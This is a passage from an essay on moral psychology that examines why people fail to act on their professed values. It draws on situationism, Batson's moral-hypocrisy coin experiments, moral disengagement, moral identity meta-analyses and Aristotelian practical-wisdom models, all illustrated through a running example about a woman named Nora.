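Miller, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks that we do have global traits, but that most of them are neither virtues nor vices because they combine good dispositions with bad ones. A typical person really wants to relieve other people's suffering, but she also very much wants to avoid embarrassment and blame. When she is the only one who can hear the seizure, she usually acts on the first desire. When four others can hear it, her character is the same, but helping feels less urgent and looking foolish feels more likely.

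This fits the trembling students better than local traits do, because it explains why they were upset. It also fits the old belief, which Miller traces to Plato and Aristotle, that virtue is rare. Many defenders of virtue ethics now rely on that belief, because if hardly anyone is virtuous, experiments in which most people behave badly do not count against the theory. Doris answers that virtue ethics then loses much of its appeal, which came from promising a realistic picture of what ordinary people can become.

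Mixed traits may explain too much. We can credit compassion when someone helps and blame fear of embarrassment when she doesn't, so no result would count against the theory. To test it, a researcher would have to predict which circumstances will bring out which desire, then find the same pattern in the same people in quite different settings. Such a pattern would be close to an if–then profile with moral content. The older experiments can't supply one because they observed each person only once.

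The two sides now disagree less about how people behave than about whether the consistency that remains should be called character. Character predicts a person's average behaviour much better than it predicts a single act, which is hard to predict even from a long record. An if–then profile can also give some indication of when a person is likely to fail. A general value such as honesty is therefore a poor predictor of what someone will do on a particular occasion if we know nothing about the situation.

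On the situationist reading, Nora's afternoon has little to do with how strongly she objects to luring people into danger. A man she respected asked her for a small favour, face to face, and most people in her position would have done it, as 83% of the Amsterdam students did. She might well have refused if a second researcher in the room had objected, or if the request had come by email from a stranger, although the danger to the volunteers would have been the same. The Amsterdam experiment had only one version, so we can't tell from it which of these details mattered. But if Nora gives in to people she admires year after year, and resists pressure from everyone else, then the pattern is due to her character as much as her situation, and a close friend could have predicted what she did.

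## Fourth explanation: the value was not held as professed

A friend who had for years watched Nora give in to people she admires might start to doubt what she says about her values. The earlier explanations mostly assume that she holds those values and that something kept her from acting on them. According to the fourth explanation, people's conduct shows what they value, so nothing kept Nora from acting on her values. Much of the apparent gap between values and actions is, on this view, a gap between the values people profess and the values they hold.

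We already reason this way outside morality. If a man says he loves opera but has turned down free tickets for ten years, we conclude that he likes the idea of loving opera more than opera itself. Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices, partly because people have to give something up when they choose but usually not when they talk. People even benefit from professing moral values, since others trust and admire those who seem to care about honesty or the weak. We should therefore expect people to profess stronger moral values than they are willing to act on when doing so requires sacrifice.

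People can overstate their commitment to a value without lying. Children learn to say that honesty matters long before they have to give up anything for it, and an adult who has never had to give up much for her values can be wrong about how much she would sacrifice for them. That would explain why so many people act against their professed values without a struggle, and why their oversights tend to benefit them.

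But a choice shows only that a person wanted one thing more than another on that occasion. Nora may have cared about the volunteers and cared even more about the researcher's opinion. To show that people don't hold the values they profess, we need evidence that they mainly want to look moral, and that they stop acting morally when they can look moral anyway.

### Batson's coin

The psychologist Daniel Batson looked for that evidence in a series of experiments, beginning with *In a Very Different Voice* (1997). Each participant had to assign two tasks, one to herself and one to a person she would not meet. One task came with a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered no reward. When the experimenters did not mention morality, 16 of 20 students gave themselves the good task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral.

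In the next experiment, the instructions suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of them took the good task. A fair coin would produce nine or more wins out of ten only about 1% of the time, so some of them must have ignored the result or misreported it. They could have taken the good task without flipping the coin, as others did. Batson concluded that they wanted to appear moral and, if possible, avoid the sacrifice of being moral, which he calls moral hypocrisy.

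Ten coin flips are a small sample, but Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, repeated the test online with 1,151 people. This time the tasks were five minutes and 20 minutes of arithmetic. In two of the three experiments, people could flip their own coin. In the other, they could ask a computer to draw for them, and it always assigned them the long task, so the researchers knew who had cheated.

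About half of the people who flip a real coin win honestly. If a share *s* of all flippers take the better task, the share of losers who cheated is about 2*s* − 1. The last column shows this estimate for the coin experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | Used the coin or draw | Of these, took the better task | Losers who cheated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *In a Very Different Voice*, coin | 20 | 50% | 90% | 80% |
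| Dong and colleagues, first coin experiment | 218 | 46% | 68% | 37% |
| Same, computer draw | 326 | 72% | 88% | 88% |
| Same, second coin experiment | 607 | 40% | 69% | 39% |

The computer draw led to far more cheating than the coins did, perhaps because people did not think its result was binding. After the computer announced their task, they had to start it themselves, and Dong and colleagues suspect that some were unsure how the draw worked. In the coin experiments, about six in ten losers honestly reported that they had lost and accepted an extra 15 minutes of arithmetic, although nobody could have checked. In addition, 7 to 9% of all participants chose the long task without flipping a coin.

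One result supports the sceptical view quite strongly. Before the choice, people rated how important it was to them to be caring, fair and honest. In both coin experiments, those who gave high ratings cheated about as often as those who gave low ones. The high raters cheated less only with the computer draw, when they may have suspected that the experimenters could see what they did.

The people who cheat also seem to know what they are doing. *Moral hypocrisy* (Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz, 2014) found that people dividing money with someone else would let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. People who had fooled themselves into thinking they were being fair would have had no reason to avoid a coin they couldn't fudge. But in the same experiments, people who scored high on universalism were more likely to act with integrity, while those who scored high on conformity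 were more likely to act hypocritically. So a questionnaire does identify some people who mean what they say about fairness.

If people need to talk themselves into cheating, keeping their minds busy should make them more honest. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 211 Chinese students in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*. 157 of the students chose a supposedly random draw, which always gave them maths problems instead of a picture game. Students who were trying to remember a string like "f594jn8" overrode the draw less often than students who had to remember only "3333333". This fits the idea that they held a standard of fairness and needed some thought to get around it. However, students with busy minds may simply follow on-screen instructions. The effect also disappeared among students who had just looked at pictures of war, and these students overrode the draw more often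 in general.

### What a mirror changed

In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two explanations for how someone can flip a coin, ignore the result and still feel fair. The person may misread the coin in their own favour, or may avoid comparing what they did with what they think is right. To rule out misreading, Batson and colleagues labelled the two sides of the coin, but the results were as unfair as before. They then sat participants in front of a mirror, which makes people more aware of themselves. With the mirror, those who flipped the coin assigned the tasks fairly, and about half gave themselves the good one.

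The mirror did not make it easier for anyone else to catch them, so it should have made no difference if they had cared only about how they looked to others. They seem to have had a standard of their own, which they could ignore only by not paying attention to it. Batson concludes, less flatteringly, that people also want to appear moral to themselves. But if a person can think well of herself only by being fair, at least while she is paying attention, then fairness matters to her to some extent.

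A third experiment complicated the result. When the researchers had not first reminded people of a moral standard, the mirror made them adjust their standards to fit their conduct, and they behaved less morally. Other studies have found that people's moral opinions shift to suit their interests. Tookey (2021), in *Self-Serving Bias in Moral Values*, gave people a fake personality test that told some they were strong-willed but not idealistic, and told others the reverse. On average, the 257 who believed their results rated the moral value of the trait they supposedly had at 5.13 out of 7, and that of the trait they supposedly lacked at 4.63. Tookey also describes an experiment in which people worked in pairs, one typing and the other doing the easier work of checking. Their opinions about fair pay shifted once they knew which role they would have, with typists tending to think they should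 get 75% of the money and checkers preferring an equal split.

Later attempts to reproduce the mirror effect have had mixed results. Falk (2021), in *Facing yourself*, found that people were less likely to give someone a painful electric shock for money when they saw their own face on live video. *Online Academic Cheating in Young Children and its Prevention* reports less cheating among children who could see themselves on screen, but the overall difference between groups was only marginally significant.

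*The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying* (Bašić and Quercia, 2020) found no such effect. Students at the University of Bonn rolled a die in private and received the number they reported, minus one, in euros. Honest reports would average 3.5. Students who watched a news presenter on their screen reported 4.70 on average, and those who watched themselves reported 4.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average dropped to 4.34 when students saw another student who could see their face and their report, but not the die. An audience that couldn't catch them lying still made them more honest, which is what we would expect if they wanted to look honest.

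Even so, the students with the news presenter took only about half of what they could have earned by lying, since always reporting a six would have raised the average to 6. The Toronto students looked up the answers to only about one problem in 15, although they believed that nobody could see them do it. Wanting to impress other people can't explain this restraint.

In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* (2001), Batson and Thompson reported evidence of hypocrisy and also of what they call overpowered integrity, in which a person sets out to be moral but gives up when she sees what she would lose. This is close to weakness of will. Batson was much harsher in *What's Wrong with Morality?* (2011), where he found "very little evidence for moral integrity". The honest losers in the later coin experiments make this hard to accept as a claim about people in general.

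### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura assumed that people have moral standards and asked how they get around them. He thought that expecting to feel guilty normally keeps a person from doing something wrong. In moral disengagement, she justifies the act to herself so that her standards no longer seem to forbid it. Luo and Bussey, in *Moral disengagement in youth*, define it by its result: people can act against their moral standards without remorse. Bandura described eight ways people morally disengage.

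| Mechanism | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Moral justification | An interrogator thinks that torturing a prisoner will save lives |
| Euphemistic language | An officer calls dead villagers "collateral damage" |
| Advantageous comparison | A man who pads his expenses thinks of colleagues who embezzle |
| Displacing responsibility | A clerk evicts a family because the bank told him to |
| Spreading responsibility | Each of 12 committee members thinks the other 11 closed the shelter |
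| Ignoring or playing down the consequences | A factory owner never visits the river downstream |
| Dehumanisation | A guard calls the prisoners animals |
| Blaming the victim | A thief says the owner should have locked the car |

In 2014 Gianluca Gini, Tiziana Pozzoli and Shelley Hymel combined 27 samples totalling 17,776 children and adolescents. Those who agreed more with such excuses were more aggressive, with a correlation of 0.28. That is near the top of the range of correlations between general values and particular kinds of behaviour, so knowing how readily a child makes excuses is at least as informative about aggression as knowing what the child values. The correlation doesn't show whether the excuses or the aggression came first. A boy who has just hit someone has a reason to agree that some children deserve it, even if he had never thought so before.

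Disengagement is weaker evidence for the fourth explanation than it may seem. A person with no objection to stealing does not need to blame the car's owner, so the excuse is a sign that she has a standard. A sceptic can answer that a standard is worth little if one convenient thought can suspend it.

*Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct* (2023) reports three studies in which people more prone to disengagement felt more guilt after they had mistreated colleagues, behaved unethically at work or cheated on a task. One likely reason is that they do more wrong and so have more to feel guilty about. Still, they would have felt little guilt if their excuses had worked completely. The excuses evidently had not removed their standards, and may only have let them set those standards aside for long enough to act.

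### Whether failing to act disproves the value

If someone seems to hold a value but acts against it when she could have acted on it, R. M. Hare would say that she did not sincerely think at the time that she ought to act on it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reconstruction, his argument starts from the plausible idea that judgments like "I ought to refuse" exist to guide what we do.

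1. A judgment guides what we do only if it entails an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
2. Statements of fact don't answer that question. A command to oneself does, such as "Let me refuse."
3. Anyone who accepts "I ought to refuse" therefore also accepts "Let me refuse."
4. Sincerely accepting a command to oneself means carrying it out, provided that the time has come and one is physically and psychologically able to.

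It follows that if Nora was able to refuse and didn't, she did not sincerely judge that she ought to refuse. Hare means that her conduct logically rules the judgment out, not just that it is good evidence of what she thought.

Hare explained apparent counterexamples in two ways. Some people can't do what they think they should, like Medea in the Greek myth, whose passions overwhelm her. Others use "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense. Nora might say "I really ought to refuse" and mean only that most decent people would say she should. Both kinds of case surely exist, but it is hard to believe that they account for every apparent failure.

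The first and last steps are the weak points. A judgment can guide someone without determining what she does, just as a doctor's advice guides patients who sometimes ignore it. Hare replied that if we separate "ought" from action, judging an act to be best becomes like judging a stone to be the roundest, which someone can do and then pick up a different stone without any oddity.

But the tie between moral judgment and motivation can be looser than Hare thought without disappearing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes, people ordinarily feel moved, at least to some degree, to do what they judge right, and their motivation usually shifts when they change their minds. Judging that a stone is round doesn't affect motivation in this way. Davidson's account was one attempt to describe this looser tie.

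Hare's argument is also about judgments of what to do now. If Nora never saw the invitation as a lure, she never commanded herself to refuse it. So even if Hare is right, her failure to refuse doesn't show that she lacks the general value.

Hare, like most people, assumed that someone either accepts a principle or doesn't. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disputes this. He thinks that to believe something is to be disposed to say it, act on it, draw conclusions from it, and feel surprised when it turns out false. A person can have some of these dispositions without the others. In a 2010 paper, he described a professor named Juliet who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet expects less of her black students and is surprised when one of them makes a clever remark. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be misleading to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent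 or that she doesn't.

We can treat values the same way. Nora is disposed to condemn people who lure others into danger, to feel angry at them and to teach her children not to do it, but she is not disposed to refuse when a man she admires asks her to help. She therefore holds the value in part, and there may be no better answer to whether she "really" holds it than a list of the dispositions she has. This description seems right to me, but it doesn't tell us which dispositions matter most. The disposition to act is probably among them, because it would be strange to say that someone holds a value if they have every related disposition except that one.

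Tamar Szabó Gendler prefers to treat the belief as fully held and add a second kind of mental state. Her example in *Alief and Belief* (2008) is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors who step onto it believe it is safe, or they would not have paid to go there, but they still tremble. Gendler says they have an "alief", an automatic reaction that combines an impression (a long way down), a feeling (fear) and an urge (get off). Evidence that the glass is strong does not change this reaction. On this view, Juliet fully believes in equal intelligence but has a conflicting alief.

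Schwitzgebel counts such reactions as part of what a person believes and Gendler doesn't, so they can agree about everything Juliet does and still describe her differently. Alief explains quick reactions better than slow ones. An automatic urge to please an important man could explain why Nora says yes in his office. Alief is a less convincing explanation of the Amsterdam students' behavior, because they had time to think.

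### Marks of a value that is held

Neither a sincere statement nor a single failure settles whether someone holds a value, so we need other evidence, such as guilt. The studies of workplace misconduct found guilt even in people who are good at excuses, and Milgram's men were visibly distressed while they obeyed. But people can also feel bad because they looked bad. Guilt is therefore the strongest evidence of a person's values when nobody else knows what she did, and when it matches the harm she caused better than it matches her embarrassment. Guilt also doesn't show whether the value is a good one. Huckleberry Finn, for example, felt guilty for helping Jim escape.

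Repair is better evidence because it demands more of a person. In Amsterdam, only nine of the 123 students who wrote the invitation (7%) then reported the experimenter, which could undo some of the harm, though others might have done so later. Researchers have also studied whether people make up for wrongdoing with good deeds, which they call moral cleansing. *The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior* points out that most of this work inferred how moral people felt from their behavior instead of measuring it. A good deed for someone other than the person harmed may also only restore the wrongdoer's opinion of herself, so warning the volunteers would be better evidence that Nora holds her value than giving to charity.

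A person who holds a value should be willing to make sacrifices for it in other situations too, and the little evidence on this supports the view that the value was not held as professed. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* reports that people who were more hypocritical in blaming others for harming someone for gain were also less willing to make an effort to benefit others. If they had held the value and failed only under one kind of temptation, we would not expect them to make less effort in a different task. The study did not directly test whether the hypocrites' moral intentions were genuine.

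Finally, we can change the pressure on people and observe what they do. When two experimenters contradicted each other in Milgram's laboratory, nearly everyone immediately stopped giving shocks, which suggests that most of the men had wanted to stop. This is probably the best evidence that people who fail to act on a value often do hold it. In Bonn, removing the observer removed a pressure to be honest, and people lied more. So a person probably holds a value if she behaves better once nobody is pushing her to do wrong, but holds it less firmly than she claims if she behaves worse once nobody is watching.

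Nearly all these results come from different groups of people, so they can't show whether those who feel guilty are also the ones who repair the harm. A better experiment would follow the same individuals. Researchers could ask each person privately what a fair way of assigning the tasks would be, then rig the draw against her so that they know if she cheats. A day later, they could offer those who cheated a chance to give up their pay to compensate the other person. Half could do so anonymously, and the rest would be told that the other person would learn of it.

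If most of them held the value but failed to act on it, many should pay even when the payment is anonymous. If they only wanted to look fair, they should pay mainly when the other person will find out. Hare could still say that someone who paid had come to hold the value overnight, but that disagreement would be mostly about what "hold" means.

Nora gets angry at stories of people tricked into harm, but she has never had to give anything up because of it. She likes to think of herself as someone who would protect them, and her friends like her for it. According to the fourth explanation, her value consists mostly of this self-image and her friends' approval, and she had no reason to find out until she had to choose between her value and a respected man's good opinion. She wrote the invitation and told herself that the experiment was his responsibility. She may feel bad about it that evening,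 but that alone won't show whether her friend was right to doubt her. Her friend was wrong if Nora then warns the volunteers, even though she will lose the researcher's respect and nobody else will ever know that she did it.

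## Fifth explanation: the value is not yet part of the person

Suppose Nora does warn the volunteers that evening. We still have to explain why she acted on her value at home but not in the researcher's office. Several psychologists and philosophers would answer that she believes in the value but hasn't made it part of herself. In their view, people reliably act on a value only when it shapes how they see themselves, what they feel and what they have learned to notice.

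Two vegetarians both think it is wrong to kill animals for food. One read a book about it last week. At a barbecue she smells the sausages, remembers the book and has to talk herself out of eating one. The other gave up meat twenty years ago. She doesn't want a sausage, and she knows to ask whether there is bacon in the beans. If the host presses her, she says "I don't eat meat" rather than "I shouldn't". Their judgments are the same, but most of us would expect the second woman to be more likely to avoid meat at the barbecue.

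The second woman has little temptation to resist, she notices the bacon, and the host's coaxing has little effect on her. Making a value part of oneself could therefore prevent several kinds of failure at once, which is the main attraction of this explanation. It is also more charitable than the previous one, because the new vegetarian isn't pretending and may be like the other woman in twenty years.

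### Blasi's three steps

In 1983, after reviewing the evidence on moral reasoning, Augusto Blasi proposed his own account, the Self Model. As Darnell and colleagues describe it, judging what is right is not enough to make a person act.

She first makes a judgment of responsibility, which means deciding that the act is required of her. Nora could think that somebody ought to stop this experiment without thinking that she has to. The students who heard a seizure along with four other listeners may likewise have been sure that the man needed help but unsure that it was up to them.

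Whether a person feels obliged to act on a value depends on her moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to her sense of self. Someone who sees herself mainly as a talented writer or a loyal colleague may know what is right but treat it as good advice for people in general rather than as an obligation of her own.

The last step is a drive for self-consistency, the desire to act in keeping with who you think you are. Blasi thought this desire supplies the motive to act. If protecting people is central to how Nora sees herself, writing the invitation would mean betraying herself, which is harder to live with than breaking an abstract principle.

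Critics have found two gaps in the model. Much good conduct happens too quickly to involve these steps, as when someone grabs a child who is about to run into the road. Blasi also doesn't say when a person's moral identity will affect their behavior, even though the same person can be scrupulous with family and ruthless at work.

### People who do act

Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed moral exemplars, people whom a panel of experts had picked for their moral commitment. They reported in 1992 that the exemplars saw little conflict between what they wanted and what was right, because their personal goals were moral goals. Many of them did not reach Kohlberg's highest stages when they reasoned about Heinz and the drug, so exceptional conduct evidently doesn't require exceptional reasoning. This fits Blasi's view better than Kohlberg's.

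But the experts chose these people because of what they had done. The interviews can show that people who act this way have a strong moral identity. They can't show that people with such an identity generally act this way, because anyone who felt just as strongly but gave up after a year would not have been on the list. The conduct may also have produced the identity, since a woman who has run a soup kitchen for thirty years will naturally think of herself as someone who feeds the hungry. In 1995 Daniel Hart and Suzanne Fegley compared adolescent exemplars with other adolescents and found that the exemplars more often described themselves in moral terms. That makes it less likely that everybody talks this way, but it doesn't show whether the identity or the conduct came first.

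### When moral identity comes to mind

In 2002, Karl Aquino and Americus Reed proposed a theory of when identity matters. A person has many identities, such as mother, accountant and football fan, but thinks of only a few at a time. In their theory, each identity is a schema, a set of linked traits, goals and habitual responses stored in memory. Moral identity guides a choice if its schema is accessible at that moment. For some people, moral identity is so central that almost anything brings it to mind, and they can act on it without deliberating, which also accounts for the case of the child in the road. For others, the situation determines whether it comes to mind. When Nora's researcher praises her writing, he brings to mind an identity unrelated to the volunteers.

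Aquino and Reed also wrote the questionnaire that most researchers now use. It lists nine traits, including "caring", "fair" and "honest". Respondents picture someone who has these traits, then rate ten statements. Some statements are about wanting to have the traits (internalisation), and others are about showing them in public, for instance through one's hobbies (symbolisation). Internalisation generally predicts moral behaviour better than symbolisation does, so at least some people's answers reflect more than a wish to look good.

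### What 111 studies found

Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies with roughly 34,000 participants. The mean correlation between moral identity and moral behaviour was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.25). It was almost the same for helping others, avoiding antisocial acts and following ethical standards at work. It varied more with the measures the researchers used.

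| How researchers measured identity and behaviour | Mean correlation |
| --- | --- |
| People rated their own identity and reported their own behaviour | 0.25 |
| People rated their own identity, and others observed or reported their behaviour | 0.21 |
| Researchers inferred identity from reaction times, or primed it | 0.11 |

The small drop from the first row to the second suggests that people who call morality central to themselves aren't just exaggerating both how much it matters to them and how morally they act. If they only wanted to appear moral, as Batson sometimes claimed, it would be hard to explain why other people's reports agree with theirs at all. But when researchers directly observed what people did, usually on a single occasion, the correlation was only 0.17.

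The bottom row is disappointing for Aquino and Reed, because priming is supposed to make moral identity accessible. But the row covers only ten studies, and priming has a poor record in general. The correlation also seemed lower in collectivist cultures (0.14) than in individualist ones (0.23), but few studies came from collectivist cultures and the difference was only marginally significant.

A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variance in behaviour. If half of all people act, this means that 39 of every 100 people with a strong moral identity fail to act, compared with 61 of every 100 with a weak one. Hertz and Krettenauer conclude that moral identity "fares no better" than other predictors, such as the emotions that children and adolescents expect to feel after doing right or wrong, which correlate 0.18 with their behaviour. The rough figure of 10% for moral reasoning, which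 had led psychologists to look for a better predictor, is higher than the 5% for moral identity.

The researchers had also expected the correlation to be stronger in older people, whose values have had longer to become part of them, but it wasn't. The questionnaires may be too crude to show such a change. A 15-year-old girl and a 50-year-old woman can both strongly agree that they want to be honest and mean very different things by it.

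Blasi claimed that moral identity makes people follow through on their judgments, not that it produces good conduct by itself, so the 5% is weaker evidence against him than it looks. Suppose that in some situation, half of the people with a strong moral identity and half of those with a weak one judge that they ought to act. Among people who make this judgment, 80% of those with a strong identity act on it, and 40% of those with a weak one. Among people who don't make it, 10% act anyway, for other reasons. Overall, 45% of people with a strong identity act, compared with 25% of people with a weak one. If the two groups are equally large, identity and behaviour correlate at only 0.21, even though a strong identity doubles the share of people who act on their judgment.

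These numbers are invented, and many other patterns would give the same correlation. To test Blasi's claim, researchers would have to measure judgment, identity and conduct in the same people and check whether judgment predicts conduct better when identity is strong. Verplanken and Holland's priming experiments come fairly close, since priming changed choices only among people whose environmental values were central to them.

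### Emotion and practised judgment

Identity can't be the only thing that motivates people to act morally, because small children help others long before they have a moral identity, which usually forms in adolescence. Some studies have found a link between moral emotions and behaviour in two-year-olds. In one long-term study, children who spontaneously shared at an early age were more helpful than their peers up to 17 years later, and their sympathy partly explained the connection. The psychologist Martin Hoffman argued that moral principles learned from lectures and sermons have little force without empathy.

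Moral identity also tends to correlate with moral emotion. Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2019), in *Linking moral identity with moral emotions*, found a correlation of 0.38 with people's general tendency to feel moral emotions and 0.24 with the moral emotions they felt at a particular time.

Darnell and colleagues think that practical wisdom combines these parts. Aristotle held that children acquire good habits before they understand them. A boy whose parents have taught him to tell the truth, and to feel ashamed when he lies, has what Aristotle calls natural virtue. But years later a dying friend may ask him about her husband, when he knows that the husband has been unfaithful for most of their marriage. Honesty and compassion now conflict, and he can't work out what to do from habit alone. He needs judgment, which comes with experience. Cleverness is not enough, because a swindler can have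 it too.

Their model has four components, each with a counterpart in Rest's.

| Component | What it does | Counterpart in Rest's model | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutive function | Notices that a situation calls for a virtue, and which one | Sensitivity | Very little |
| Integrative function | Weighs virtues that conflict | Judgment | Rest compares possible actions, not virtues |
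| Blueprint | Supplies a rough idea of a good life, to which the person fits her moral identity | Motivation | Rest puts moral values above all others, but a good life may sometimes put art or knowledge first |
| Emotional regulation | Brings feelings into line with good judgment | Implementation | Rest means the strength and skill to carry out a decision |

The models differ most in the bottom row. Rest would want Nora to have the nerve to refuse even though she longs for the researcher's approval. In the practical-wisdom model, she would learn to care less about the approval of a man who asks for such things, and to feel some horror at writing "exciting" about an experiment that will harm people. She would still feel strong emotions, since someone with practical wisdom is angry at injustice in proportion to how bad it is. Aristotle would say that Rest describes self-control and the practical-wisdom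 model describes virtue.

### Testing the model

Kristjánsson, Darnell and colleagues (2020), in *Phronesis*, tested the model on 285 adults and 207 pupils aged 15 to 17. Participants read two dilemmas, one about friends who cheat in a test and one about whether to dismiss a friend who is the weakest worker. The researchers compared the virtues and actions participants chose with those experts preferred, and measured identity and empathy with questionnaires. The answers fitted a model in which a single factor, practical wisdom, underlies all four components. People who scored higher on this factor also scored higher on prosocial behaviour. *A multifunction approach to assessing Aristotelian phronesis* (2022) reports the same pattern among British adults and adolescents and calls it a "proof of concept".

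"Behaviour" here means answers to statements such as "When people ask me to help them, I don't hesitate." Kristjánsson and colleagues acknowledge that they had only a stand-in for moral action and so did not directly test whether practical wisdom closes the gap. Their scale for taking other people's perspectives also had low reliability, at 0.59 among the adults and 0.47 among the pupils, while researchers usually want at least 0.7.

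A much larger study, *Was Aristotle right about moral decision-making?* (McLoughlin, Thoma and Kristjánsson, 2025), found ten components instead of four. The researchers put 189 questions to 1,998 people who were representative of the British population by age, sex and ethnicity, and derived the number of components from the answers. Emotion, for example, split into feeling good about doing right, feeling bad about doing wrong, and keeping one's composure. The same ten appeared in new samples of 997 people in Britain and 988 in the United States. But when the researchers tried to group the ten under the original four, and those four under a single factor for practical wisdom, the calculation for the British sample did not reach a solution. This can happen when a model is too complicated for the data, so it doesn't prove the model wrong, but it leaves the single factor without support.

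In the same British sample, people's skill at identifying the virtues at stake was almost unrelated to how carefully they deliberated, how much being moral mattered to them or how well they managed their emotions. So a person can apparently be good at recognising which virtues are at stake without caring much about being moral. If these qualities grow together into one virtue, they haven't yet done so in most people.

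McLoughlin and colleagues then asked whether the ten components predict anything that a standard questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, equality and loyalty does not. For the eight kinds of moral disengagement, the components explained another 8 to 26 percentage points of the variance. These are large gains, but again they link one questionnaire to another. Someone who has just said that she would feel terrible about damaging a colleague's reputation is unlikely to say a few pages later that doing so is excusable. People who said they aspired to become better also tended to score higher on narcissism, which is some reason to doubt self-ratings of moral identity.

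### Whether practical wisdom is more than its parts

Christian Miller, who thinks most of us have mixed traits, doubts that practical wisdom exists. He counted seven functions that philosophers have given it, including setting goals, finding ways to achieve them and handling conflicts, and later added two more. He sees no reason why a single trait should perform them all, and suspects that "practical wisdom" is only a convenient label for separate abilities.

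The psychologist Daniel Lapsley reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that we don't need the concept of practical wisdom if we can translate it into concepts psychologists already use, and that it is unclear what the concept explains if we can't. He compares it to the ether, which physicists once thought was needed to carry light through space but later abandoned. According to *Wisdom in the digital age*, he also doubts that moral identity is always good, and that thinking and feeling are separate enough to count as different components.

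Kristján Kristjánsson and Blaine Fowers replied to both critics in *Phronesis as moral decathlon* (2022). A decathlon has ten events but is also a sport of its own. A decathlete as muscular as a champion shot-putter will run a slower 1,500 metres, so she has to develop each ability with the others in mind. Practical wisdom could be composite in the same way. Deciding whether to report a colleague, for example, takes both compassion and judgment, because someone who lacks judgment may cover up for a dangerous colleague and someone who lacks compassion may report him for something trivial.

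The analogy shows that combining abilities can take skill, but it also helps the critics. A decathlon score is the sum of the points from ten events, so anyone who knows the ten results can name the winner without mentioning a further "decathlon ability". To answer Miller, researchers would have to show that the way a person's abilities work together predicts what she does better than the separate abilities do. The gains that McLoughlin and colleagues found don't show this, because the researchers entered the ten components into their analysis separately. In response to the failure of the four-part structure, they argue that a company can have four aims without having exactly four departments. This is a fair defence of Aristotle's list of functions, but a critic can still ask whether those functions belong to a single ability.

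### Explaining the gap or renaming it

Sanderse (2026) raises a more basic problem in *Does practical wisdom solve the moral knowledge-action gap?* For Aristotle, practical wisdom ends in a reasoned decision, not necessarily in an act. Sanderse argues that the four-part model departs from him by including the act. If practical wisdom includes acting well by definition, people who have it will never show a gap, but only because we wouldn't call them wise if they did. Defenders of the model can point out that Aristotle denies that the same person can be practically wise and weak-willed. That may mean the model is faithful to Aristotle after all, but it doesn't help us understand Nora.

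Explanations based on moral identity can be circular in the same way. If our only evidence that a value isn't part of Nora is that she failed to act on it, we can't explain her failure by saying the value isn't part of her. We need to measure, before she acts, how far she has made the value her own, and self-ratings may not be good enough. The psychologist David Moshman points out that a person's identity is a theory about herself, which can be false like any theory. Marco Perugini and Luigi Leone seem to have found an example in 2009, when they overpaid participants, apparently by mistake. People's ratings of their own moral identity predicted how they answered written dilemmas, but not whether they returned the extra money.

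A better measure would rely less on what people say when asked about morality. Researchers could record how people describe themselves in an open-ended interview, what their friends have seen them give up for the value, and which moral details they notice in a story without prompting. Months later, the same people would face a real choice they did not know was part of the study. The researchers would also have to find out who judged that they ought to act and that it was up to them to do so. They could ask afterwards, for example, but people might then adjust their answers to fit what they did.

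If this explanation is right, the early measures should predict which people act on the same moral judgment, even among those who faced the same temptation. If they don't, calling a value "part of the person" only praises people who act well, without explaining why they do. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a group in which 60% follow through and one in which 50% do, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group, counting only those who judged that they ought to act.

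If someone had asked Nora to describe herself on the morning of the meeting, she would probably have said that she writes well and that people can rely on her. She would not have mentioned protecting strangers, although she would have agreed at once, and sincerely, that nobody should lure them into danger. The researcher's request appealed to the way she already saw herself. On the way home she may have thought that somebody ought to warn the volunteers, and then needed most of the evening to realise that she would have to do it. By warning them she loses the good opinion of a man she admires, but when someone next asks her for such a favour, she will remember that she warned them and may find it easier to refuse.

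## What narrows the gap, and what that says about its cause

Each of the five explanations suggests a different remedy, so trying a remedy can also test the explanation behind it. If Nora knew she ought to refuse and lacked only the will, reminding her of her value would not help. The table lists what should help under each explanation and what happened when researchers tried something similar.

| Explanation | What should help | What happened |
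| --- | --- | --- |
| The will fails | Deciding in advance, so that there is less to decide under temptation | If–then plans help people reach many kinds of goal, but few tests involved moral ones |
| The value is not brought to bear | Bringing the value to mind, or showing where it applies | A general reminder did not reduce cheating, but a class about one specific practice changed what students bought |
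| The situation outweighs character | Changing the situation and leaving people's values alone | Changing a default had a very large effect |
| The value was not held as professed | Making the right act cheaper or more public | The class worked although it did neither |
| The value is not yet part of the person | Years of practice, since arguments alone should do little | Ethics professors have stricter views than their colleagues but behave much like them, and the trials were too short to test practice |

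If an intervention narrows the gap between people's values and their actions, that doesn't prove what caused the gap. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. An intervention that fails in a good test is often more informative about the cause.

### If–then plans

An if–then plan, or implementation intention, has the form "if X happens, I will do Y", and a person makes it before the situation arises. Someone who wants to stop gossiping might decide, "If Tom brings up Maria's divorce, I will ask about his holiday." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan links a cue to a response, so that the situation sets off the behaviour. This could help a person with a weak will, who no longer has to decide while tempted. It could equally help a person who forgets, because the cue brings the intention back.

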